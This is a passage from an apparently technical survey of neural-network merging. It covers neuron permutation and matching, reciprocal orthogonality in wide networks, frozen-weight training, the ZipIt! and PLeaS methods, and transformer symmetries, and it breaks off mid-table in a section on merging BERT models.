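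They also shuffled the neurons of both networks at random before merging them. In wide networks, accuracy stayed high, and the loss barrier was nearly the same as after weight matching. This confirms that wide networks merge well in any order, but it adds little to the result of merging without matching. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that common ways of setting the initial weights favour no particular order, and that gradient-based training treats all orders alike. Two separately trained networks are therefore already in random order relative to each other, so another shuffle makes no difference on average.

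### How one set of weights can hold two networks

The |x| example shows how extra neurons can make matching unnecessary. Suppose each model has four hidden neurons but uses only two. Model A uses the first two, with incoming weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and outgoing weights (1, 1, 0, 0). Model B uses the last two, with incoming weights (0, 0, 1, −1) and outgoing weights (0, 0, 1, 1). The plain average has incoming weights (½, −½, ½, −½) and outgoing weights of ½ throughout, so it computes ½|x|. Doubling the output recovers |x|, whereas with only two neurons per model, the same merge gave zero for every input.

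*Do We Really Need Permutations?* gives two conditions under which this works in deeper networks. Here a_ℓ and b_ℓ are the outputs of layer ℓ in models A and B, and biases are omitted.

- Reciprocal orthogonality means that each model's weights give zero when applied to the other model's activations: W_ℓᴬ b_{ℓ−1} = 0 and W_ℓᴮ a_{ℓ−1} = 0, for every layer after the first.
- Weak additivity means that applying ReLU to a weighted average of the two models' inputs to it gives the same result as averaging after the ReLU. For an equal merge, this is ReLU(u + v) = ReLU(u) + ReLU(v), where u and v are the values that the two models feed into the ReLU.

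If both hold, then layer ℓ of the equally weighted merge outputs

2^(−ℓ) (a_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The proof goes layer by layer. In the first layer both models receive the same input, so the merged network feeds ½(W₁ᴬ x + W₁ᴮ x) into the ReLU, and weak additivity turns this into ½(a₁ + b₁). Now suppose that the formula holds for layer ℓ − 1. The next layer multiplies that output by the average of the two weight matrices:

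½ (W_ℓᴬ + W_ℓᴮ) · 2^(−(ℓ−1)) (a_{ℓ−1} + b_{ℓ−1}) = 2^(−ℓ) (W_ℓᴬ a_{ℓ−1} + W_ℓᴬ b_{ℓ−1} + W_ℓᴮ a_{ℓ−1} + W_ℓᴮ b_{ℓ−1})

Reciprocal orthogonality removes the two middle terms, which mix one model's weights with the other's activations. Applying ReLU to the remaining terms gives 2^(−ℓ) (a_ℓ + b_ℓ), and the same argument applies to the next layer.

In a network with eight layers and no normalization, the merged output is therefore (a + b)/256, or 1/128 of the parents' mean. Suppose the mean logits for three classes are 4, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. These logits give that class a probability of 94% and a loss of 0.07. Dividing them by 128 leaves the first class ahead, but its probability drops to 34% and the loss rises to 1.08. The inverse temperature restores the mean logits by multiplying the merged output by 128.

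For a blend with weights λ and 1 − λ, the factors are λ^ℓ and (1 − λ)^ℓ. In the eight-layer network, a 60/40 blend gives the first model 96% of the weight in the final output. Most blends along the line therefore behave much like one of the two models, and only those near the midpoint combine them about equally.

In the experiments, the cosine similarity between each merged layer's output and the average of the parents' outputs rose with width and was close to 1 at the last layer of the widest networks. The outputs shrank exponentially with depth only in the fully connected networks, probably because BatchNorm offset the shrinkage in VGG-11 and ResNet-20. The formula also implies that the merged network makes the same predictions as an ensemble of its parents. Ensembles usually beat their members, as they did in every column of Horoi and colleagues' comparison, but these merged networks mostly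 lost between 0.5 and 3 points. The two conditions therefore hold only approximately, even at these widths.

### Why width makes the conditions hold

Part of the weak additivity comes from having many neurons. For two random vectors u and v with independent Gaussian entries, the cosine similarity between ReLU(u + v) and ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) approaches about 0.93 as the number of entries grows. The widest trained networks scored higher, so something besides width must contribute.

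Ito, Yamada and their co-authors attribute the rest to the small share of neurons that are active. In the widest networks, most neurons receive inputs close to zero for any image. If 5% of the neurons in each network are active and their positions are random, only about 5% of A's active neurons share a position with one of B's. At every other position, at most one of the two values is far from zero, so adding them before the ReLU gives nearly the same result as adding them after it. The overlap between the two networks' active neurons did fall as the networks widened.

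Reciprocal orthogonality also improved with width. The size of W_ℓᴬ b_{ℓ−1} relative to that of W_ℓᴬ a_{ℓ−1} fell as the networks widened in every layer except the first, where both models receive the same image. The paper relates both conditions to the low rank of the weight matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and in wide trained networks it is small compared with the number of neurons. A matrix that responds to few directions is more likely to produce almost no output from another network's activations. Low rank does not by itself mean that few neurons are active, as the paper acknowledges, but the two changed together in its experiments.

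Weight matching works in the opposite way, by making the two weight matrices as similar as possible. If the matrices were equal, W_ℓᴬ b_{ℓ−1} would equal W_ℓᴬ a_{ℓ−1}, which is far from zero. Weight matching increased the overlap between the two networks' active neurons. A low barrier can thus come from two networks that are nearly alike or from two that barely interact. One could also choose a reordering that makes the networks barely interact.

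A simpler explanation, that the loss changes little around any very wide network, does not fully account for the result. Ito, Yamada and their co-authors tested it by moving a trained network in a random direction by the distance between it and its partner. This hardly affected accuracy in wide networks, so the loss is flatter there. But a random change spreads over so many weights that the activations stay almost the same, and the activations of two separately trained networks did not behave this way. Flatness also doesn't explain why the merged networks needed the temperature correction.

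### Weight decay and other training settings

Wide networks also need the right training settings to merge well. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, and stronger decay tends to produce matrices of lower rank. Most of the results in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* used a decay of 0.003. With a decay of 0.0001, the merged VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks had large barriers, and both conditions and the layer formula no longer held. The appendix states that smaller decay gives smaller barriers in wide networks, but this contradicts the experiment and is probably a mistake.

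The stronger weight decay setting is unusually high, six times the 0.0005 that Ainsworth and colleagues used for their CIFAR networks. Someone who receives two finished networks cannot change how they were trained, so a naive merge is risky unless the networks are very wide and known to have been trained with strong weight decay.

Better training can make merging harder. When Ito, Yamada and their co-authors switched to Sophia, an optimizer that also estimates the curvature of the loss, the individual networks became more accurate but the barriers grew. Wider networks still had smaller barriers, but these stayed clearly above zero for every network except the fully connected one on MNIST. The researchers kept the weight decay at 0.003 and did not retune the other settings, so the comparison may understate how well networks trained with Sophia can merge.

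The barriers were also lower when the fully connected networks had either BatchNorm or skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Neither changed reciprocal orthogonality much, so they must help in some other way.

### Fixing some weights so that neurons keep their places

Someone who controls the training can try to prevent the mismatch. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Training-time Neuron Alignment through Permutation Subspace for Improving Linear Mode Connectivity*, freeze a random share of the weights, usually 40%, at their initial values. Every model starts from the same initial weights and has the same ones frozen. At each step, the update is

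w ← w − η (m ⊙ g)

where g is the gradient, η the learning rate and m a mask with 0 for each frozen weight and 1 for each weight that can change. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Neurons with different frozen weights are no longer interchangeable, which should make it harder for the same feature to end up in different positions in different models.

The table shows the accuracy of a model made by averaging two models, with and without weight matching after training. The fully connected networks have 200 neurons per layer.

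| Networks and data | Ordinary training, naive merge | Frozen weights, naive merge | Ordinary training, weight matching | Frozen weights, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 31.9% | 43.7% | 44.7% | 48.5% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 36.1% | 46.2% | 53.7% | 53.6% |
| 5 hidden layers, MNIST | 59.4% | 84.8% | 96.9% | 97.1% |
| 6 hidden layers, MNIST | 63.7% | 87.5% | 96.8% | 96.9% |

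Freezing weights improved the naive merge in every row, but matching after ordinary training worked better than freezing alone. Doing both added a clear gain only in the first row, where freezing had also made the individual models more accurate (48.4% against 44.2% in a related experiment), so the gain may not come from better alignment. Freezing is most useful when matching afterwards is impractical, for example with many models. With five small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, freezing raised the accuracy of the averaged model from 21.3% to 48.3%, still well below the individual models' average of 65.5%.

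Freezing too many weights makes the individual models less accurate. For the small convolutional network, freezing between 40% and 60% improved both the individual models and the merge. Setting the chosen weights to zero instead of freezing them also reduced barriers. However, networks with 80% or more of their weights set to zero could not learn, and zeroing just 20% ruined a pre-trained vision transformer.

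The shared starting point makes these results hard to interpret. Having 40% of their weights in common brings the models closer together whether or not their neurons are better aligned, and closeness alone lowers barriers. The supporting theorem does not separate the two effects either. For networks with one hidden layer and random weights, it bounds the gap between the blended network's output and the blend of the two networks' outputs. The bound is proportional to √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of frozen incoming weights, so freezing 40% lowers it by only 23%.

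A stricter test gives each model its own random starting weights and shares only the fixed ones. In W-asymmetric networks, which Lim and colleagues introduced in 2024, the fixed weights are constants that are part of the architecture. They proved that if every neuron has a different, non-empty set of fixed incoming weights, any reordering of neurons generally changes the network's function. Bürgin and colleagues show that this may still not be enough in practice, because the neurons only have to be interchangeable on the inputs the network actually receives.

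Suppose a layer has two inputs that are always equal, like two neighbouring pixels of the same colour. Neuron 1's weight on the first input is fixed at 0, as is neuron 2's weight on the second. The neurons have different fixed weights, but each can compute any multiple of the shared value s with the same trainable weight. Neither arrangement of features has an advantage, so separate training runs can still place the features in different orders.

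In a simple example, two neurons each receive two inputs that both equal s. The weight on the first input is fixed at 5 for neuron 1 and −5 for neuron 2, and each neuron trains its own weight w on the second input. Before the ReLU, neuron 1 computes (5 + w)s and neuron 2 computes (−5 + w)s. If the task needs the features 4s and −4s, neuron 1 can produce 4s with w = −1 and neuron 2 can produce −4s with w = 1. The opposite arrangement needs weights of −9 and 9. Weight decay penalises these larger weights more, so separate runs should tend to learn the first arrangement.

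Bürgin and colleagues call the smallest trainable weights that let neuron i compute a given function its realization cost. When the inputs lie in a k-dimensional subspace, a neuron's function before the ReLU is set by k coefficients, a, and the cost is

√((a − vᵢ)ᵀ Sᵢ⁻¹ (a − vᵢ))

Here vᵢ is the part of the neuron's fixed weights that affects these inputs, and Sᵢ describes how easily its trainable weights can change the function in each direction. The formula assumes that the neuron can compute every such function. If vᵢ and Sᵢ are nearly the same for all neurons, the formula gives every arrangement about the same value, and the neurons remain interchangeable. Fixed weights keep neurons in place only if these values differ enough between arrangements to steer training toward one. The same architecture may therefore need matching on one dataset and not on another.

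## Merging models trained on different data

Most of the merges described so far combined networks trained on the same data. It is harder to merge a model that recognises dogs with one that recognises birds into a single network that does both, because each model has neurons for features that are useful only for its own task.

A one-to-one match gives every neuron a partner, even when no suitable one is left. Suppose it pairs a neuron that detects floppy ears in the dog model with one that detects beaks in the bird model. Before the ReLU, the ear neuron has a value of 4 for a dog and 0 for a bird, and the beak neuron has the reverse. Their average is 2 for both animals. Later layers then receive an ear signal that is too weak for dogs and false for birds, and a beak signal that is too weak for birds and false for dogs.

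Stoica, Bolya and colleagues (2023) point out in *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training* that no reordering of a bird model's neurons lowers its loss on dogs. Each end of the straight line between the weights of a bird model and a dog model therefore has high loss on one of the two tasks, and the network in the middle may have high loss on both.

*Toward Data Efficient Model Merging between Different Datasets without Performance Degradation* (2023) defines the goal as a merged model whose loss on an equal mixture of the two datasets is close to the loss of a model trained on that mixture. The loss barrier is a poor measure of this because it compares the merged model with its parents, and both parents do badly on the mixture. In one of Stoica and colleagues' tests, each parent was about 83% accurate on the 50 classes it had learned but only 42% on all 100. A merged model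 could match its parents on the mixture and still be much worse than each parent on the classes that parent had learned, so an ensemble of the parents is a better comparison.

### Early attempts

Some of the first methods came from federated learning, in which many devices train models on private data and share only the weights. *Deep Model Merging* (Khan, Nief and colleagues, 2024) lists two that match neurons before averaging. Probabilistic federated neural matching uses a Bayesian model to assign each device's neurons to those of a shared global model. Federated matched averaging (Hongyi Wang and colleagues, 2020) matches the neurons by applying the Hungarian algorithm repeatedly.

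Ainsworth and colleagues point out that federated matched averaging merges small models into a larger one, does not support the residual connections or normalization layers that most modern image networks have, and matches the layers in a single pass. To test the effect of using a single pass, they limited their own weight matching to one pass on two ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet. The merged network's accuracy was about 7%, compared with 51% when they repeated the passes until the matching stopped changing.

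They also merged two ResNet20 networks trained on different parts of CIFAR-100. One network's data contained 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the second network's data had the opposite proportions. They used weight matching because it needs no data, which matters if privacy rules prevent combining the two datasets. The merged network had a lower test loss than either parent, but it was not more accurate. It also performed worse than the ensemble and a network trained on all the data.

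A model can lower its loss without getting more answers right if it assigns less probability to its wrong ones. Giving the correct class a probability of 10% instead of 1% halves the loss on that image, from 4.6 to 2.3, although the answer is probably still wrong. This fits Ainsworth and colleagues' finding that the merged network was much better calibrated than its parents and about as well calibrated as the ensemble. The test was also fairly mild because both networks were trained on all 100 classes, so most features one learned should have been of some use to the other.

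### Merging neurons within one model

Stoica and colleagues dropped the rule that every merged neuron must combine one neuron from each model. Their method, ZipIt!, can also average two neurons from the same model. For a layer with n neurons, it works as follows:

1. Run a small set of unlabelled images through both models, and put the layer's neurons from both into one list of 2n.
2. Calculate the correlation between every two neurons in the list.
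3. Pair the two most correlated neurons, remove them from the list, and repeat until there are n pairs.
4. Average each pair to get the n neurons of the merged layer.
5. In the next layer, use each merged value in place of both of the neurons it came from.

Suppose the dog model has two nearly identical fur detectors and the bird model has two nearly identical feather detectors. ZipIt! can merge the fur detectors into one neuron and the feather detectors into another, and lose almost nothing. Matching neurons one-to-one between the models would instead average each fur detector with a feather detector.

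The merged weights are

W_ℓ = M_ℓᴬ W_ℓᴬ U_{ℓ−1}ᴬ + M_ℓᴮ W_ℓᴮ U_{ℓ−1}ᴮ

The M matrices average the paired neurons, and the U matrices copy the previous layer's merged values back to each model's original positions. If every pair has one neuron from each model, the result is the usual average of A's weights and B's reordered weights.

The method depends on redundant neurons. Entezari and colleagues bounded the gap that remains after reordering in networks with one hidden layer, and Stoica and colleagues tightened this bound for models with redundant neurons. If a share Γ < 1/2 of the neurons is redundant, the bound is multiplied by (1 − 2Γ)^(1/(2d+4)), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs and a quarter of the neurons redundant, this lowers the bound by only 3%. When at least half are redundant, the bound is zero, because half of the merged layer is enough to hold each model.

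ZipIt! can also merge only the first part of the two networks and leave the later layers separate. Each input then passes through the shared layers once, followed by the remaining layers of one parent or both. Stoica and colleagues tested full and partial merging on pairs of networks trained from different random starts on different classes. The table gives the accuracy on all the classes together. They used ResNet-20s for CIFAR-10 (four times the usual width) and CIFAR-100 (eight times), and ordinary ResNet-50s for ImageNet.

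| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 + 5 classes | CIFAR-100, 50 + 50 classes | ImageNet, 200 + 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parent alone (average) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 36.3% |
| Naive merge | 43.0% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Weight matching | 46.2% | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Activation matching | 58.4% | 42.8% | 8.6% |
| ZipIt!, all layers merged | 79.1% | 54.9% | 8.6% |
| ZipIt!, later layers separate | 83.8% | 70.2% | 60.9% |
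| *Computation for the row above, compared with one parent* | 1.34× | 1.33× | 1.81× |
| Ensemble (2× computation) | 87.4% | 73.5% | 63.3% |

Merging within models helped a lot on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but made no difference on ImageNet. Stoica and colleagues think the ImageNet networks had few redundant neurons to merge. On CIFAR-100, the benefit also depended on width. ZipIt! was no better than activation matching when the networks were less than four times the usual width. As they widened, ZipIt! approached the ensemble's accuracy, while the other two matching methods levelled off at around 45%. Every merged network had its BatchNorm averages recalculated, so outdated averages do not explain these differences.

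The last ImageNet result saved little computation or memory. The merged network shared only its first 10 layers, which cut the ensemble's computation by 10%. In a standard ResNet-50, those layers hold less than 1% of the weights, so the merged network takes up almost as much memory as both parents together. Sharing 22 layers reduced the computation to 1.55 times that of one parent, but it also reduced the accuracy to 55.8%.

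Stoica and colleagues also merged ResNet-50 networks trained on four separate datasets, one of dogs, one of pets and two of birds. They classified each image with the original classifier for its dataset. Pairs of networks merged up to the last layer averaged 35.7% accuracy with activation matching and 37.1% with ZipIt!, compared with 75.5% for the ensemble. With only the first 10 layers shared, ZipIt! reached 68.7%. When they merged nearly every layer of all four networks at once, accuracy fell to 16.8% with ZipIt! and 15.3% with activation matching.

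### Matching some neurons and refitting the weights

*PLeaS* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2024) keeps some neurons separate in every layer instead of leaving whole layers separate. It first matches the two models' neurons by their activations. In each layer, it then merges only the k pairs whose activations are closest and keeps the other neurons from both models. A layer of width d therefore becomes 2d − k neurons wide. For example, merging three pairs from two five-neuron layers gives a layer of seven neurons.

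The user sets the total size, and PLeaS decides how to divide it among the layers. To predict which layers could be merged with the least loss of accuracy, Nasery and colleagues merged one layer at a time, then all the layers except one, and measured accuracy on ImageNet each time. Dividing the size this way worked better than merging the same share of every layer.

The second step replaces the averaged weights. Even when two neurons match well, their average differs from both, and the old weights of the next layer do not suit it. PLeaS instead looks for the weights W that minimise

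‖W (Z_ℓᴬ + P_ℓ Z_ℓᴮ) − (Z_{ℓ+1}ᴬ + P_{ℓ+1} Z_{ℓ+1}ᴮ)‖²

Here Z holds a layer's activations on a set of inputs, and P reorders model B's neurons. The first bracket is the sum of the two models' matched activations in one layer, and the second is the same sum in the next layer. PLeaS uses ordinary least squares, separately for each layer, to fit the weights that best map the first sum to the second. On a single graphics card, the matching took about two minutes and the fitting about four.

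The main test used two ResNet-50 networks trained separately on ImageNet. Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each on DomainNet, which contains pictures of the same 345 kinds of object in different styles. They used clip art, infographics, paintings and photographs, and merged models that had different base networks and had learned different styles. The table shows average accuracy over the six pairs of styles. The ensemble, which is twice the size of one parent, reached 57.4%.

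| Method | Same size as one parent | 1.2× | 1.55× | 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation matching, then averaging | 16.3% | 45.5% | 52.2% | 54.8% |
| ZipIt! | 26.6% | 45.4% | 52.4% | 54.7% |
| PLeaS | 38.3% | 51.9% | 55.0% | 56.4% |

The first 20% of extra size improved accuracy far more than any later addition. It nearly tripled the accuracy of plain matching and averaging, as one would expect if the worst-matched neurons cause most of the accuracy loss. ZipIt! outperformed plain matching only when the merged network had to be the same size as a parent.

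This experiment also tested whether matching is needed. An older method, RegMean, fits the merged weights by least squares without reordering neurons, and averaged only 12.1%. Adding the matching step raised this to 30.6%, and fitting the sum of the two models' activations, as PLeaS does, raised it to about 40%. PLeaS can be used without knowing which kind of image it is given, unlike the task-specific corrections that Sharma and colleagues used for models from two bases.

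However, a shared starting point mattered more than the merging method. When Nasery and colleagues repeated the test with models fine-tuned from a single base network, a naive merge averaged 53.3%, versus 1.5% with two bases. The styles were the same in both tests, so the different data alone does not explain the naive merge's low score with two bases. With a shared base, PLeaS reached 54.8% at the same size and 58.5% at 1.2 times the size, close to the ensemble's 58.6%.

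Nasery and colleagues also merged ResNet-50 networks trained on the bird, dog and pet datasets, and reported much higher accuracies than Stoica and colleagues had. PLeaS averaged 74.9% at the same size as one parent, compared with 66.9% for ZipIt! and 82.9% for the ensemble. But Nasery and colleagues trained a new final classifier for each merged network on labelled images, while the earlier test used the original classifiers. The higher accuracies suggest that merged networks keep much of the useful information in a form that the old classifiers cannot use. Retraining the last layer on a few labelled examples is probably worth trying before giving up on a merge.

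PLeaS needs unlabelled images, but they do not have to come from the original training data. Using ImageNet images instead to match the neurons and fit the weights lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on DomainNet and less than 4 on the animal datasets, when the merged network was the same size as one parent.

### Reordering neurons to keep the models apart

ZipIt! and PLeaS both look for neurons similar enough to combine. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) instead look for an order of neurons that makes each model's weights produce almost no output when applied to the other's activations. They had found, in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, that this property, called reciprocal orthogonality, partly explains why very wide networks can merge without matching neurons. The new method aims to produce it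 in narrower networks.

For hidden layer ℓ, with activations a_ℓ in model A and b_ℓ in model B, the method looks for the reordering P of B's neurons that minimises the average over inputs of

‖W_{ℓ+1}ᴬ P b_ℓ‖² + ‖W_{ℓ+1}ᴮ Pᵀ a_ℓ‖²

The first term measures how strongly A's next layer responds to B's activations, and the second measures how strongly B's next layer responds to A's activations. Both are zero if the models do not interfere with each other.

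The models of |x| with four hidden neurons show how the new method differs from weight matching. Suppose both models use their first two neurons, with outgoing weights of 1, and leave the other two unused. For the input 3, both models have activations (3, 0, 0, 0). Applying either model's outgoing weights to the other's activations gives 3, so the objective is 9 + 9 = 18. Weight matching would keep this order because the two models are already identical. The new method would move the two neurons B uses to the last two positions, which A leaves unused, and the objective would fall to 0.

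Few neurons in a real network are completely unused, so the search has to compromise. It tends to place B's most active neurons where A's outgoing weights are small, and A's most active neurons where B's outgoing weights are small. The order of neurons in the next layer does not affect the objective, because reordering numbers does not change the sum of their squares. Each layer can therefore be solved separately, unlike in weight matching, where the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours.

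Ito and colleagues estimate the activations from 1% of the training images, without labels. They also have a version that needs no data. It ignores the ReLU and replaces the activations with the weights that produce them:

‖W_{ℓ+1}ᴬ P W_ℓᴮ‖² + ‖W_{ℓ+1}ᴮ Pᵀ W_ℓᴬ‖²

### The search

Interference depends on combinations of neurons. Two of B's neurons that are active together may interfere more together than separately, or they may cancel each other out. This makes the search a quadratic assignment problem, which is much harder than the linear assignment problem in activation matching. Ito and colleagues find an approximate solution with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which C²M³ also uses. The search starts from B's existing order and allows blended matches X along the way. At each step, it uses the gradient to find the one-to-one order Q with the lowest estimated interference, then moves X a fraction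 α of the way towards Q. The objective becomes J(X) − αg + α²c, where J(X) is its value before the step, g is the initial rate of improvement and c is the curvature. The best α is the smaller of g/(2c) and 1.

When the improvement becomes negligible, the algorithm rounds X to the nearest one-to-one order, compares the result with the best one-to-one order it found along the way, and keeps the better of the two. The comparison is useful because rounding can undo much of the improvement. The blended problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a poor blended solution, but the best blend may be far from any one-to-one order. Each step takes time proportional to the cube of the layer's width, so the search is slow for very wide networks.

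### Why the weights are added

For models trained on different data, Ito and colleagues add the two models' weights instead of averaging them. Under reciprocal orthogonality and weak additivity, averaging halves the signal at every layer, producing the factor 2^(−ℓ) in the layer formula. Adding the weights removes that factor, so layer ℓ of the merged network outputs a_ℓ + b_ℓ, with B already reordered. The final outputs are the sum of the two models' logits.

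In a residual network without normalization, adding the weights also keeps the output of each block's two weight layers in proportion to the skip connection, whereas averaging would shrink that output to a quarter of its proper size. Adding keeps the biases in proportion to the signal too. In a plain ReLU network, adding gives exactly the same predictions as averaging the weights and then applying Qu and Horvath's bias calibration, which shrinks each bias to match the weakened signal.

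Ito and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori that adding the weights of separately trained models can approximately preserve each model's predictions on the data it was trained on. The proof covers shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks, and assumes that inputs from the two datasets are nearly perpendicular and that training used weight decay.

### Results on the same data

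Ito and colleagues first tested the search on pairs of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. Here they averaged the weights of each pair, as in earlier work. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over three pairs.

| Network and data | Originals | Naive merge | Weight matching | New search, weights only | New search, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
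| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.5% | 85.1% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20, 16× width, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 89.5% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, 2× width, CIFAR-100 | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-20, 32× width, CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 70.2% | 73.2% |

The new search beat weight matching everywhere except on MNIST. Merging VGG-11 models at their standard width lost nothing on CIFAR-10, whereas merging them without matching had previously required 16 times the width. The ResNets still needed a lot of extra width. The version of the search that uses no data was almost as good as the one that uses data on most networks, but 2 to 3 points worse on the ResNets.

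For one pair of networks in each row, Ito and colleagues also measured the loss over a triangle in weight space whose corners were model A, the reordered model B and the sum of their weights. After adjusting the confidence of the outputs, they found low loss throughout the triangle, which supports adding the weights as well as averaging them.

The comparison with weight matching may be less general than it looks. Horoi and colleagues' ResNet20 networks were only 8 times wider than usual, yet weight matching produced a merged network with 74.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with an average of 78.8% for the original networks. That merged network was more accurate than any in the last row of the table, and almost as accurate as that row's original networks. Training settings probably explain much of the difference. Ito and colleagues used a strong weight decay of 0.003, as in their earlier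 work, where much weaker decay had produced large barriers between networks merged without matching. They did not report results with weaker decay for the new search.

### Results on different data

Ito and colleagues then merged fully connected networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and convolutional networks trained on different halves of CIFAR-10. On the ResNet-20 pair, with 16 times the usual width, the search with activations reached 83.3% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for the ensemble and 65.3% for the method of Xu and colleagues, which matches neurons by both weights and activations. On the other two pairs, the new search was slightly less accurate than the ensemble but much more accurate than every other merging method, including ZipIt! with all layers merged. Ito and colleagues tuned ZipIt! and Xu and colleagues' method separately for each pair of models on validation data,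 so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

Weight matching was less accurate than the naive merge on all three pairs, and the strong weight decay may again be part of the reason. This does not always happen with different data. Weight matching beat the naive merge in all three of Stoica and colleagues' tests on split classes. Still, the result shows that making two models' weights as similar as possible can be worse than leaving the neurons unaligned.

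The CIFAR-10 task was easier than ordinary ten-class classification. Each model had five outputs, and Ito and colleagues relabelled the second half of the classes to use the same five, so the first output stands for "aeroplane" in one model and "dog" in the other. The merged network counts as correct if it picks the first output for either, and it cannot distinguish the two. Its 83.3% accuracy is therefore not comparable with the 79.1% that ZipIt! reached on all ten classes. The ensemble is also a weak reference here, because the model that was not trained on dogs still adds its scores to those of the model that was, and may outweigh them.

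The other methods did not get a full variance correction. For convolutional networks trained on the same data, Ito and colleagues recalculated the BatchNorm averages after every merge, including the naive and weight-matched ones, which provides most of the benefit of REPAIR. They did not say whether they also did this for the models trained on different data. The fully connected networks had no correction, since they have no BatchNorm. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the new method added weights and biases while the others averaged them, so part of its advantage there may come from better-scaled biases rather than the order of the neurons. Applying REPAIR or bias calibration to the other methods would show whether it does.

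The experiments used only small images, 28 or 32 pixels a side, and the ResNets were 16 or 32 times wider than the standard version. Ito and colleagues name narrower networks and language models as future work. Ordinary ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet may be much harder to merge, because keeping two models separate requires spare neurons, and Stoica and colleagues found little sign of redundancy in such networks. PLeaS with some extra width is still the best-tested option for merging them.

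## Merging transformers

Most of the experiments described so far merged fully connected or convolutional networks, but current language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its results to it in two steps. Attention first moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network with one hidden layer processes each token separately.

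### What can change without changing the output

A transformer allows more changes than reordering neurons. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, describe four kinds.

| Part | Change that leaves the output the same | Separate choice for each |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | Any reordering | Layer |
| Attention heads | Any reordering, or splitting one head into several | Layer |
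| Space inside a head | Any invertible map | Head |
| Residual stream | Any rotation or reflection | Network |

Feed-forward neurons work like the hidden neurons of a fully connected network, so the usual reordering applies.

An attention layer has several heads. Each head multiplies one token's vector x by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and another token's vector y by a matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of the query and the key is the attention score, which determines how much information the first token receives from the second. That information is W_O W_V y, where W_V and W_O are two more matrices. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering them doesn't change the result. Replacing a head with two copies that split its output weights, for example 30% and 70%, doesn't change it either.

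The attention score equals xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y, so it depends on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K leaves this product unchanged. Likewise, for any invertible matrix N, replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ leaves W_O W_V unchanged.

Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, show how this freedom can spoil an average. Suppose two heads compute the same thing, but one has queries c times as large and keys c times as small. Averaging their weights multiplies every attention score by

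(1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4

This is 1.56 for c = 4, and it grows without limit as c increases. If the second head's queries and keys all have the opposite sign instead, the weights average to zero, and the merged head attends equally to every token.

Maurya and colleagues merge the products W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V and then split each result back into two matrices. The merged product may have a higher rank than one head can hold, so they either keep only its strongest directions or make the head wider. They tested this on models fine-tuned from a shared base. Merging separately trained models would first require matching their heads and aligning their residual streams.

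Some models allow fewer choices of M within each attention head. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives the example of RoPE, a common way of encoding token positions. RoPE rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on position, so M has to be compatible with those rotations.

### One rotation for the whole residual stream

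Many transformers normalise the stream before each step reads it. RMSNorm does this by dividing a vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation G does not change a vector's length, so

RMSNorm(G x) = G RMSNorm(x)

Multiplying every matrix that writes to the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix G, and every matrix that reads from it by Gᵀ, rotates the stream without changing the model's output. The next matrix can absorb any learned scaling in the normalization. A model with LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries, can be rewritten as an RMSNorm model with the same output.

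All the layers must use the same G because each one adds its result to the stream. Suppose the stream holds (3, 1) and a layer adds (2, 0), which gives (5, 1). If we swap the two coordinates of the stream but not those of the layer's result, the sum is (1, 3) + (2, 0) = (3, 3) instead of (1, 5). The layer's result needs the same swap, as does everything else added to the stream, from the token embeddings to the final output. A 12-layer transformer can therefore have 12 different orders of feed-forward neurons but only one alignment of its residual stream.

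Because of this freedom, the streams of two separately trained models can differ by a rotation that no reordering can undo. Kapoor and colleagues' results for vision transformers are consistent with this.

### BERT models from different starting points

*Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (Verma and Elbayad, 2024) was among the first papers to merge separately trained transformers by reordering their features. Verma and Elbayad used five BERT models trained with different random initializations and data orders, which gave ten pairs. They ran 100,000 sentences from a collection of books through each model and matched features by their correlations.

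For each pair of attention heads, one from each model, they first found the best match between the heads' features. They then paired whole heads to maximise the total correlation. To measure the barrier, they hid 15% of the tokens in Wikipedia text and tested how well 21 blends of each pair of models could predict them.

| What they matched | Loss barrier |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.95 |
| Feed-forward neurons only | 4.31 |
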